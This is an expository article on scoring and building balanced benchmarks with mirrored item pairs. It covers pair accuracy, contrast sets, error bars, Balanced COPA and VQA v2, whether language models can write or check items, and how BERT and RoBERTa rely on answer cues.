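On a balanced set, item accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly, and pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which it answers both items correctly. A fixed options-only rule gives the same answer to both items in a pair, so its item accuracy is 50% and its pair accuracy is zero. Tossing a coin for each item also gives an item accuracy of 50%, but a pair accuracy of 25%.

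No options-only strategy beats a coin flip on pairs. Suppose a model that sees only the options picks $a_1$ with probability $t$. Without the stem, $t$ is the same for both items. To get both right, the model must pick $a_1$ on one item and $a_2$ on the other, which has probability $t(1-t)$. This is at most 1/4, reached when $t = 1/2$. If cues make the model choose "She was in a good mood" 63% of the time, it gets both the humming-woman item and the trembling-woman item right only 23% of the time.

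The limit assumes that the model answers each item separately. A model that remembers its last answer and knows how the set works could pick the other option for the second item in a pair, and would get half of the pairs right without reading a stem.

Item accuracy limits what pair accuracy can be. Let $a$ be the item accuracy and $c$ the pair accuracy in a set of $n$ pairs. The model then gives $2n(1-a)$ wrong answers. Pair accuracy is lowest if every wrong answer falls in a different pair, which leaves $n - 2n(1-a)$ pairs intact, a share of $2a-1$. It is highest if the wrong answers always come in twos, in which case the share of correct pairs equals the share of correct items. Since $c$ can't be negative:

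$$\max(0,\ 2a-1)\ \le\ c\ \le\ a$$

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, derive these limits in terms of numbers of items. A model with an item accuracy $a$ of 75% can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 50% to 75%. If its success on one item were independent of its success on the other, pair accuracy would be $a^2$, or about 56%.

Pair accuracy is at its lower limit when a model can solve a share $k$ of the pairs and applies a fixed options-only rule to the rest. The rule gets one item right in each remaining pair, so item accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$, which looks respectable even if $k$ is small. Pair accuracy is exactly $k$ because it gives no credit for half-correct pairs. If $k$ is 50%, item accuracy is 75% and pair accuracy is 50%.

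The same scoring suits older tests with paired items. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a reader has to say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Researchers long scored the two sentences separately. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only if a model got both right, and RoBERTa's score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. They warn that paired scoring does not remove every shortcut, because a model can still get a pair right if each sentence contains its own cue.

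### What pair accuracy shows in Com2Sense

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *COM2SENSE*, built a benchmark around pair accuracy. It has about 4,000 pairs of statements, and a model must judge each statement true or false. One true statement is that if you drop milk on the floor, it is better to clean it up with a mop than with a broom. Replacing "milk" with "cereal" makes it false. In effect, every item has the same two options, "true" and "false", and the two statements are the mirrored stems. The table gives the results in per cent, with the lowest possible pair accuracy and the value for independent errors calculated from item accuracy:

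| | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy | Lowest possible | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 51.8 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 26.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 59.4 | 33.3 | 18.7 | 35.2 |
| T5-large | 60.6 | 41.8 | 21.1 | 36.7 |
| UnifiedQA-large | 60.8 | 34.8 | 21.7 | 37.0 |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.5 | 45.3 | 27.1 | 40.4 |
| UnifiedQA-3B | 71.3 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 50.9 |
| People | 96.5 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

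UnifiedQA-3B, the best model, got 71% of the statements right but only 51% of the pairs. Independent errors would have given it about 50% of the pairs, so getting one statement right made the model hardly any more likely to get its partner right. BERT-base's item accuracy is close to that of random guessing, but its pair accuracy is only half the 25% expected from guessing. It got exactly one statement right in 78% of the pairs, so it usually gave both statements the same verdict. T5-large and UnifiedQA-large have nearly the same item accuracy, but T5-large's pair accuracy is seven points higher.

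A model can have a pair accuracy near $a^2$ without treating the two items independently, because two effects can cancel out. If some pairs are easier than others, the model's successes will cluster in the easy ones, which raises pair accuracy. When the two items of a pair are equally hard, pair accuracy equals $a^2$ plus the variance in the model's chance of success across pairs. A tendency to give both items the same answer lowers pair accuracy. UnifiedQA-3B's result might reflect both effects.

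Singh and colleagues paid workers a bonus for statements that a RoBERTa model misclassified, and discarded any pair in which the model classified both statements correctly. This filtering probably lowered the pair accuracy of similar models. People, whose errors have little in common with RoBERTa's, got 95% of the pairs right.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model needs both halves of a pair in training. They trained DeBERTa-large on 800 statements, either one from each of 800 pairs or both from each of 400 pairs. Using complete pairs raised item accuracy from 56.5% to 63.5% and pair accuracy from 19.0% to 40.5%. Both training sets were the same size, so the gain came from seeing how a small change reverses the answer.

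To compare models with different item accuracies, Johnson and Marasović propose a measure called relative consistency. They consider every way of distributing a model's correct answers over the items and calculate how often the resulting pair accuracy would be no higher than the model's own. In their example of 100 pairs, one model has 65% item accuracy and 45% pair accuracy, and another has 75% and 55%. The second model is better on both measures, but its relative consistency is only 37%, compared with 93% for the first, because 55% is slightly below the pair accuracy expected at 75% item accuracy. The calculation treats all items as equally hard, so a high value can also come from a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

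Recent results differ on how much pair accuracy adds to item accuracy. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on pairs of slightly different texts, some from a hate-speech test and some from film reviews. Pair accuracy was always within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two item accuracies, and they conclude that pair accuracy is largely redundant. But these models were right more than 90% of the time, so pair accuracy could not have fallen far below that product. For example, if both item accuracies are 94%, pair accuracy is 88.4% when errors are independent and cannot be lower than 88.0%.

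Pair accuracy is more informative for weaker models. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tests whether models keep track of the currently valid value in a conversation. The small model Qwen-7B answered 43.4% of its items correctly, but it got both items right in only 2.7% of pairs, far below the 19% expected if its errors were independent. It evidently chose the same value in both versions most of the time. Someone who saw only the item accuracy might think the model could do the task almost half the time.

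### Sets with more than one changed item

Researchers sometimes write several changed versions of one test item. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call such a group a contrast set. Experts write the versions by making small changes that usually alter the correct answer. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a model answers every item correctly, including the original. If each set has just one changed item, this is the same as pair accuracy.

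Larger sets are harder to answer entirely correctly. If a model answers each item correctly with probability $a$, independently of the others, it gets all $k$ items in a set right with probability $a^k$. At 90% item accuracy, this probability is 81% for two items but only 59% for five. Contrast consistency is therefore comparable only between sets of similar size.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made contrast sets for ten benchmarks. Scoring both versions together was most revealing for sentence parsing, where a program has to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A leading parser got 64.7% of such decisions right in the original test and 46.0% in the changed sentences, but got both versions right in only 17.3% of the sets. It seems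 to have attached the phrase to the same word whatever followed "with", much as an options-only rule keeps choosing the same option.

They also point out that a low value of the measure shows that a model gets the task wrong near the tested items, but a high value can't show that it would handle every other possible change.

### Why pairs need their own error bars

The usual standard error for an accuracy assumes that every item is a separate draw from a large pool of possible questions. The items of a pair are not, since they share their options and often most of their subject matter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups, which takes into account how similar the scores within each group are. For a set of $n$ pairs, Miller's formula reduces to

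$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{2n}\,(1+\phi)}$$

where $\phi$ is the correlation between a model's scores on the two items of a pair. It can be calculated from the two accuracies as $\phi = (c - a^2)/(a(1-a))$.

If $\phi$ is zero, the formula is the ordinary one for $2n$ items. If $\phi$ is 1, the model always gets both items in a pair right or both wrong, so the mirrored items add no information and the standard error is 41% larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that ignoring groups can matter even more in reading tests, where one passage may have many questions. In one such test, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

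With mirrored items, clustering by pair can also shrink the standard error. A fixed options-only rule gets exactly one item right in every pair, so $\phi$ is −1 and the clustered standard error is zero. Zero is correct because the rule would score 50% on any sample of pairs. On Com2Sense's 2,779 test pairs, BERT-base has a $\phi$ of about −0.56, and clustering lowers its standard error from 0.67 to 0.45 percentage points. For T5-large, $\phi$ is about 0.22, and clustering raises the standard error from 0.66 to 0.72 points.

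Pair accuracy doesn't need this correction, because each pair gives a single result. Its standard error is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, where $c$ is the pair accuracy and $n$ is the number of pairs, not items. In a set of 500 pairs, a pair accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by more than six points for the gap to be statistically significant. If both models answer the same pairs, a researcher can detect smaller gaps by calculating the difference between their results on each pair and taking the standard error of the mean difference. This removes much of the variation in difficulty, because the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

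## How are mirrored items written and checked?

The giveaway words in a pair cancel out even if the new stem is bad, because the cancellation depends only on which option is marked as the key. But if the stem fails to make the distractor the better answer, a model that understands both items will still fail the pair. If 3% of the mirrored items have faulty keys, even a perfect solver would have a pair accuracy of only 97%. Whoever makes a balanced set therefore has to write stems that reverse the answer, then check whether other people agree that they do.

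### Five rules for a new premise

The five people who wrote the new premises for Balanced COPA had a background in language processing and followed five guidelines from Kavumba and colleagues. The guidelines come without reasons, but the likely reasons are easy to reconstruct:

1. *Reuse as many words of the original premise as possible.* If mirrored premises had a vocabulary of their own, a model could recognise them and pick the option without the old cues.
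2. *Share few words with the options, except words that the original premise already shared with them.* Otherwise a model could find the key by matching words.
3. *Keep the length and style of the original premise.* Premises that are always longer than the originals are as easy to recognise as premises with unusual words.
4. *Avoid a direct association between the premise and its correct option.* A premise about a freezer with the answer "it froze" would help programs that only count how often words occur together.
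5. *Avoid slang.* COPA's own writers followed this rule, so a slang word would mark a premise as new.

One COPA item reads "The girl received a trophy" and asks for the cause. The key is "She won a spelling bee" and the distractor is "She made a new friend". Here are three invented drafts for a mirrored premise:

| Draft | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The girl received a friend request. | Rejected under the second guideline, because "friend" appears in only one option |
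| The girl received an invitation. | Rejected, because a girl who wins a spelling bee may be invited to the next round |
| The girl received a sleepover invitation. | Accepted |

The second draft follows all five guidelines, but they cover only the wording, so a writer can follow them and still leave the old key plausible. The accepted draft keeps four of the original five words and is one word longer.

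The first and fourth guidelines are hard to satisfy together. The more of the old premise a writer keeps, the fewer words are left to reverse the answer clearly. In "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", the reversal depends on "hole", which is closely associated with patching. In "The woman trembled", it depends on "trembled", which describes a common sign of nervousness. A writer who avoids such words while changing little else may produce an item that people misread.

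Writers can also use a mirrored premise that shares few words with the original. On the Balanced COPA website, one original premise is "The man broke his toe", with the options that he dropped a hammer on his foot and that he got a hole in his sock. The mirrored premise, "The man hid his feet", makes the sock the right answer. It keeps only "the man" and "his", and "feet" nearly repeats "foot" from the option that is now wrong, so a program that matches words would be misled.

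### Do people agree with the new keys?

To check the result, Kavumba and colleagues drew 100 random items from the original development set and 100 from Balanced COPA. Three crowd workers answered each item. All held the "master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. The majority answer matched the answer key for all 100 original items and 97 of the balanced ones. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.973 for the original items and 0.798 for the balanced ones.

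Fleiss' kappa compares the agreement among raters with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is the average share of rater pairs who gave the same answer to an item, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected if raters chose at random with the same overall frequencies. Three workers form three pairs, so the share for an item is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if they split two to one. When workers choose each position about equally often, $\bar P_e$ is close to 0.5, and kappa is about $1 - \frac{4}{3}s$, where $s$ is the fraction of items on which the workers split. A kappa of 0.973 then corresponds to 2 split items in 100, and 0.798 to about 15.

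The three-point fall in accuracy could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for 97 correct answers out of 100 (91.5% to 99.0%) overlaps the interval for 100 out of 100 (96.3% to 100%). The rise from 2 split items to 15 is much harder to explain by chance, since a gap this large would arise by luck only about once in a thousand comparisons.

Majority voting hides most of this difference. On the original items, 2 of the 300 individual answers were wrong. On the balanced items, between 18 and 24 must have been wrong, so a single worker's accuracy was 92% to 94%. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the mirrored items are about as difficult as the originals. That is fair for a majority vote of three workers, but it understates the difficulty for one worker, and a model's score on mirrored items is better compared with a single worker's accuracy.

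The gap may be even larger. Balanced COPA includes the original items, so they would make up about half of a random sample from it. Nearly all of the 15 items that workers disagreed on would then be among the roughly 50 mirrored items in the sample, so workers would have disagreed on more than a quarter of the mirrored items.

Kavumba and colleagues show one item with low agreement. The original premise is "I received a package in the mail", and the question asks what happened as a result. The key is "The package triggered my curiosity", and the distractor is "I took the package to the post office". The mirrored premise is "I received someone's package in the mail", which implies that the package went to the wrong address and should go back. A reader who skims past "someone's" will see the original premise and choose curiosity.

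The writer of this item followed the guidelines closely, changing one word and avoiding any obvious association with the post office. Kavumba and colleagues call such items tricky at first glance but quite obvious with more attention. This one may remain somewhat ambiguous even then, because a stranger's package can also make someone curious. Writing "my neighbour's package" would make the change more visible but add one word.

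A fall in human accuracy after editing is not unusual. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues tested themselves on four of their contrast sets, with nobody answering items they had edited. Their accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on film reviews, but from 95.2% to 88.4% on Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to.

Checking all 500 mirrored items in Balanced COPA would have cost only $150 before the marketplace's fee. Workers earned 10 cents per task, so with one item per task, three answers per item would have cost 30 cents. The original COPA study had checked every one of its items.

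### When the material already exists

Makers of other benchmarks could find part of the mirrored item instead of writing it, as Niven and Kao did for most of ARCT's negated claims. They report human accuracy only for the original items, on which untrained people scored 79.8%, so it is unclear whether the mirrored arguments are harder for people.

Visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a photograph, has a similar problem with wording that gives away the answer. In the first large dataset for the task, VQA, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87% on them without using the image. People had written the questions while looking at the images, so they rarely asked about a clock tower unless the image showed one.

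Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built a balanced version, VQA v2, by keeping each question and looking for a similar image with a different answer. The question plays the part of COPA's options, and the image plays the part of the stem. They collected the pairs in two stages:

1. A crowd worker saw the question, the original answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, as measured by an image-recognition network. The worker chose an image for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" needs an image with a woman in it.
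2. Ten other workers answered the question for the chosen image. Their most common answer became the key.

This produced about 479,000 new question-image pairs. Including the originals, VQA v2 has about 1.1 million pairs and 13 million individual answers.

For 22% of the questions, about 135,000, the first worker found no suitable image. Sometimes the object in question was so small that the similar images didn't contain it. In other cases a different answer would have required a rare image, such as one of a banana that isn't yellow. For about another 9%, the ten workers gave the same answer as before, because they disagreed with the first worker or because that worker had made a mistake. Roughly three in ten questions therefore have no partner with a different answer. These aren't a random selection, because the questions that are easiest to answer without looking at the image, such as the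 colour of a banana, are among the hardest to balance.

VQA v2 is only partly balanced. A program given only the questions scored 48.2% on the original data and 43.0% after training and testing on the balanced data. But when two images share a question and have different answers, such a program can get at most one of them right. Its limit on fully paired data would therefore be 50%, and 43.0% is not far below that.

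The second stage would also have been useful for Balanced COPA. The ten workers checked every pair by answering without knowing which answer the first worker had in mind. In Balanced COPA, the writer of each item decided the correct answer, and outside readers checked only a sample.

### How often should an edit change the answer?

Every mirrored item reverses the answer, but some editing projects also include edits that preserve it. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, who proposed the $z$ test for giveaway words, studied which mix of these two kinds of edits removes cues. They define a word's edit sensitivity as the probability that an edit changed the label, given that the word appears in the edited item.

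The simplest case is a word that stays in place during the edit. Let $p$ be the share of original items in which the word goes with a certain label, and let $s$ be the edit sensitivity. If editors reverse both labels equally often, the share among the edited items is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)s$$

If $s$ is one half, $p'$ is 50% whatever $p$ was. If $s$ is 1, $p'$ is $1-p$, so the cue is as strong as before but points the other way. Pooling the edited items with an equal number of originals gives a share of $(p+p')/2$, which is 50% only if $s$ is 1. For the word "a" in COPA, with a productivity of 57.5%, the formulas give:

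| Share of edits that reverse the answer | Edited items alone | Edited items with their originals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| 100% | 42.5% | 50.0% |

The share of edits that should reverse the answer therefore depends on whether the test set includes the original items. If it does, every edit should reverse the answer, and if it contains only the edited items, half should.

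Gardner, Merrill and colleagues prove a more general result for edited items alone, which also covers words that editors add or remove. If the original data contain a cue, editors can remove it only by reversing the label half the time, or by adding the word to every item that lacks it and deleting it from every item that has it. The second option makes no sense for language.

The proof assumes that whether a word is present, whether an editor changes it and whether the label changes are all independent. Real edits break this assumption because editors change words in order to change the label. For example, someone who turns a favourable film review into a hostile one will change "amazing". Gardner, Merrill and colleagues say that human editors cannot realistically meet the condition, and they offer the result as guidance for monitoring a project.

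Edit sensitivity was measured on two contrast sets. In the one for BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43. Many words in the original questions appeared with the answer "yes" more often than chance would explain, but almost none did in the edited questions. This fits the theory, although the contrast set has only 339 edited questions, too few to reveal weak cues. In the set for IMDb, a collection of film reviews, every edit reversed the verdict, so the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word. The edited reviews were about as imbalanced as the originals.

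A sensitivity of 1.00 looks like a failure only because these figures leave out the original reviews. Combining the original and edited reviews would cancel the imbalance for words the editors kept, as combining the two halves does in Balanced COPA, but not for words they replaced.

### Can language models write the new stems?

Writing mirrored items by hand is slow but manageable. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues needed one to three minutes per edited item for most of their benchmarks, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, but sentence parsing took 15 minutes per item. They recommend that a benchmark's own authors make the edits, because crowd workers may not know exactly what the benchmark should test. A language model can draft an item in seconds, but how much time this saves depends on how many drafts are usable.

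In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had models write what are in effect mirrored items. Each model received a multiple-choice question and had to change the question, but not the options, so that the option listed before the original correct answer became the only correct one. In the example given to the models, "What is the capital of France?" becomes "What is the capital of England?", and the answer changes from Paris to London. Each model then answered the question it had written.

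On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the model's own intended key, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.26, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.47. With four options, 0.47 would mean choosing the intended key about 60% of the time. The standard errors are at least 0.16, too large to rank the models, and newer models may do better. These scores are not acceptance rates, because a failure can come from a bad question or from a bad answer to a good one. But they are too low to justify accepting a key just because the model that wrote the question intended it.

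A mirrored item is easier to write when the stem states the answer. *COFFEQA* (2026), a method for making training data, gives a model a passage and a new answer and prompts it to replace the old answer wherever it occurs, leaving the rest unchanged. This works for a passage that names a person or a place. A COPA premise contains neither option, so the model has nothing to replace and must think of a new event.

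Roemmele and Gordon had eleven open models write complete COPA items and sampled 300 from each for people to check. An item was valid if an expert judged the intended key to be the better answer and two crowd workers then chose it independently. Llama 2 70B did best, with 46% of its items valid, and BLOOM-7B did worst, with 10%. One of COPA's original writers would have added 62% of Llama's valid items to the benchmark, or about 29% of all its sampled drafts. These models are several years old, so current ones would probably do better.

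Two rejected drafts show what a mirrored item has to avoid. In one, the premise was "I ate the moldy bread", and the options "I vomited" and "I developed an unusual stomachache" were equally plausible. In the other, the premise was that a woman was arrested, and the distractor for the cause was "She was a zombie". A distractor like this would be almost impossible to mirror, because no everyday premise makes it the right answer.

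People accept a larger share of automatically generated items in tests of grammar. Many of these tests use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, of which only one is acceptable. For *CxMP* (2026), one such benchmark, 168 native English speakers checked 896 generated items, three per item. The majority chose the intended answer for 96.7% of the items, and all three agreed on 83.6%. Balanced COPA's figures are nearly the same, at 97% and about 85%.

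*FreqBLiMP* (2026) varies how common the words in a pair are. At least two of three native speakers supported the intended key in 593 of 720 pairs (82.4%), and at least two supported the opposite answer in only 11. In most of the remaining pairs, the speakers could not decide, often because they didn't know a word. Balanced COPA's workers had to choose one of two options, so they may have agreed partly by guessing.

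Checking can take as long as writing. Each participant in the *CxMP* check spent about 10 minutes on 16 items, which adds up to 28 hours for the whole set, or 31 hours per 1,000 items. Experts needed 17 to 50 hours to write 1,000 edits by hand. Using a model to write the drafts therefore saves perhaps half of the labour, and less if people reject many of them. Crowd workers in Roemmele and Gordon's study earned $6 for judging 50 items. Their judgements cost about 27 cents per valid item, not counting the time an expert spent reading all 3,300 drafts.

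### Can language models check the keys?

A second model could do the checking to save the remaining labour. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on two sets of minimal pairs with public judgements from individual people: 348 English pairs with about 20 judges per pair, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judges per pair. A good checker should flag the 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs in which no more than half of the judges chose the intended sentence.

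Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, chose the better sentence in each pair. On the English pairs, they agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they flagged only 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single human judge flagged 47%. Because most of the answer keys are right, a checker that approved every English pair, and so found no errors, would still agree with the human judges about 95% of the time.

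Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more of the doubtful pairs but also raised more false alarms. Showing them the intended answer and asking whether native speakers would accept it didn't help overall. No method did more than trivially better than one human judge on the English pairs, as measured by a score that combines missed errors and false alarms.

Deleting pairs that a checker has wrongly flagged also makes a benchmark easier. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller open models on pairs that people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on pairs flagged by the main checker, Gemini rating single sentences, than on pairs it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. On the French set, the checker removed 426 pairs, of which only 85 were doubtful, and kept another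 27 doubtful ones. The models' ranking hardly changed, but all ten looked more capable than they were.

A replication on Dutch sentences, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. All three datasets concern grammar, and the checkers were not their developers' strongest models, so the size of the effect may differ for mirrored questions. The same cause probably applies to them too, since models tend to misjudge the same items. In 2020, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues kept models out of the editing process for a related reason, so that the items would not reflect one particular model's weaknesses.

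### A checklist for writing and checking

1. Keep the options exactly as they are and change only the stem. If the originals will be part of the set, every change should reverse the answer.
2. For each new stem, write down why the old key is now the worse answer. This would have caught the spelling-bee invitation.
3. If a single word reverses the answer, choose one that a hurried reader will notice.
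4. Compare the length and vocabulary of the old and new stems across the whole set, since a small difference in each item can add up to a recognisable pattern.
5. Give every mirrored item to several people who have not seen the intended key, and let them say that they cannot decide.
6. Report results for original and mirrored items separately, with the number of split votes and the accuracy of single readers.
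7. If a mirrored item fails and nobody can repair it, remove its original too, because an original without a partner brings its cues back.
8. Keep a record of the items that nobody could mirror. As with the yellow bananas, they may be the ones with the strongest cues.
9. Use language models for drafts if they save time, but let people decide which items to delete.

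## What did balancing reveal about BERT and RoBERTa?

BERT and RoBERTa were among the best language models available when the two balanced sets appeared in 2019. Google released BERT in 2018, and Facebook released RoBERTa in 2019. Both were trained on ordinary text to guess hidden words, and BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT's training text was about 3.3 billion words and word fragments from books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained without the sentence-pair task and on far more text, 160 gigabytes in total. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa have about 340 and 355 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes them tiny by today's standards.

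To use either model on a benchmark, researchers usually fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on items from that benchmark.

### BERT's scores on ARCT

ARCT looked hard in 2018, when only one system in a public competition scored above 60%. That system, GIST, had first been trained on NLI data and averaged 71.1%. BERT's best run then reached 77.0%, less than three points below the 79.8% average of untrained people. The Gradient remarked that other researchers might have just published a new record, but Niven and Kao distrusted the result. To solve the item about Google, a reader has to know that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly, and ARCT doesn't supply that knowledge.

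BERT's 77% was the best of 20 runs with different random seeds. In five of them, BERT failed to learn even the training items properly and scored close to chance on the test, a known problem with small datasets. These failures pull the mean down to 67.1%. The median is 71.2%, and the 15 successful runs average 71.6%, so a typical successful run was about level with GIST.

Niven and Kao also trained BERT on parts of each item. The table gives its accuracy in per cent on the original and the balanced test:

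| Input | Original, median | Original, best | Balanced, median | Balanced, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole item | 71.2 | 77.0 | 50.5 | 53.3 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 |

On the original test, the best run with warrants alone reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains together to account for the full 77%. The sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separate experiments, and the median with either addition is lower than the median for warrants alone. A model that *can* reach 71% from the warrants might also use a better method when given the whole argument.

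On the balanced test, which is more direct, BERT's mean accuracy was 50.4%, and its best run scored 53.3%. Niven and Kao still trained BERT on the original items, adding only copies with the two warrants in swapped positions. Results were similar without these copies. They used balanced validation data to choose the best version of the model from each run.

Even the 53.3% is no sign of skill. Random guessing on the balanced test's 888 items has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the best of 20 attempts would score about 53% on average. BERT's scores also varied slightly less between runs than random guesses would. This fits a model that usually picks the same warrant for both claims in a pair, and so gets one of the two items right. If BERT still scored 71% on the original half, it must have scored about 29% on the mirrored half.

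Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes BERT after fine-tuning on ARCT's 1,210 original training items. But those items reward a preference for "not", so the result can't show what BERT would have learned from items without this bias.

### What happened with negated claims in training

Niven and Kao report in a footnote that BERT scored above chance on the balanced test when it was also trained on balanced items, but they give no figure. They attribute the gain to cues in the combination of claim and warrant.

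The item about Google shows how such a cue could work. Both the claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and the correct warrant contain "not" in the original item, and neither does in the mirrored one. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" only when the claim has one would get both items right without understanding search engines. Mirroring changes the claim and the correct warrant together, so it doesn't cancel this kind of cue.

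Niven and Kao trained on the original data for their main result because such combinations then occur with different frequencies in training and testing, so a model gains little by learning them. This makes the balanced test stricter but leaves open whether some of the gain from balanced training came from real understanding.

### Training on Balanced COPA

Kavumba and colleagues put the mirrored items in the training data and tested every model on COPA's 500 original test items, so none of their scores comes from a balanced test. To look for reliance on cues, they compared accuracy on the 190 Easy items, which RoBERTa had solved from the options alone, with accuracy on the 310 Hard items.

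Balanced COPA has twice as many training items as the original. To separate the effect of balance from the effect of size, they also trained each model on half of it, which gives 500 items, the same number as in the original. The table shows the mean accuracy in per cent over three random seeds and the spread between them, from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*:

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard | Overall |
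|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9 ± 4.4 | 71.9 ± 2.5 | 76.5 ± 2.7 |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8 ± 1.9 | 72.8 ± 3.1 | 74.3 ± 2.2 |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7 ± 0.4 | 74.4 ± 0.9 | 74.5 ± 0.7 |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6 ± 1.1 | 85.3 ± 2.0 | 87.7 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4 ± 1.1 | 85.4 ± 2.9 | 86.1 ± 2.2 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9 ± 2.1 | 89.0 ± 0.8 | 89.0 ± 0.3 |

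With only three seeds, a cautious reader might trust a difference only if it is larger than the sum of the two spreads. Between the original and the full balanced training set, BERT's 9.2-point loss on Easy items exceeds that threshold, but its 2.5-point gain on Hard items and 2.0-point loss overall do not. RoBERTa's 3.7-point gain on Hard items exceeds it and its 1.3-point gain overall barely does, but its 2.7-point loss on Easy items does not.

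When the training sets are the same size, balancing no longer gives a clear benefit on Hard items. BERT gains 0.9 points and RoBERTa 0.1, which Kavumba and colleagues count as improvements, but both gains are far below the spread. The losses on Easy items remain, at 7.1 points for BERT and 4.2 for RoBERTa, and both losses pass the test. Balancing therefore removed an advantage on Easy items, but RoBERTa's gain on Hard items when the training sets differed in size may have come from having twice as much data.

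This comparison somewhat disadvantages the balanced items. Each pair shares its options, so 500 balanced items contain less varied text than 500 original ones. A model that learns equally well from them may be learning more from each distinct option.

The spread also reflects only randomness in training, not the choice of test items. With 310 Hard items, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Because all the models were tested on the same items, only part of this uncertainty cancels out when comparing them.

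### Did BERT have to be forced?

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT learns the task "to a certain degree when forced to". The claim that it learns the task to a certain degree is well supported. In balanced training items, an option's wording alone doesn't predict whether it is correct, so BERT's 74.5% accuracy must come mostly from relating the premise to the options.

The word "forced" is harder to defend, because BERT scored 71.9% on the Hard items even after training on the original data, while options-only runs averaged 35% on them. BERT was evidently already using the premise, and balanced training mainly removed the extra accuracy it got from cues.

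BERT also had much of its ability before any training on COPA. Kavumba and colleagues used the part of BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows another to choose the option that made the more likely sequence, with the cause first and the effect second. The large version scored 65.0% and the smaller one 66.4%. BERT's 74.5% is only three points above the 71.4% scored by the best earlier program, which relied on word statistics, so BERT may have learned only a modest amount of causal reasoning.

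A further experiment kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Trained on the original items, this classifier scored 80.5% on Easy items and 66.3% on Hard ones. Trained on the balanced items, it scored 72.6% and 69.1%. The classifier could therefore easily pick up the cues from BERT's existing representation of the text.

### Did RoBERTa ignore the cues?

The same study contradicts itself about RoBERTa. According to the abstract and conclusion, RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues, but according to the results section, RoBERTa's lower accuracy on Hard items is a sign of some reliance. The interpretation in the results section fits the data better.

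RoBERTa scored 6.3 points higher on Easy items than on Hard ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). BERT's gap was larger, at 12.0 points, but BERT also made more errors overall. RoBERTa got 14.7% of the Hard items and 8.4% of the Easy ones wrong, while BERT got 28.1% and 16.1% wrong. Both models' error rates were therefore about 1.75 times as high on Hard items as on Easy ones.

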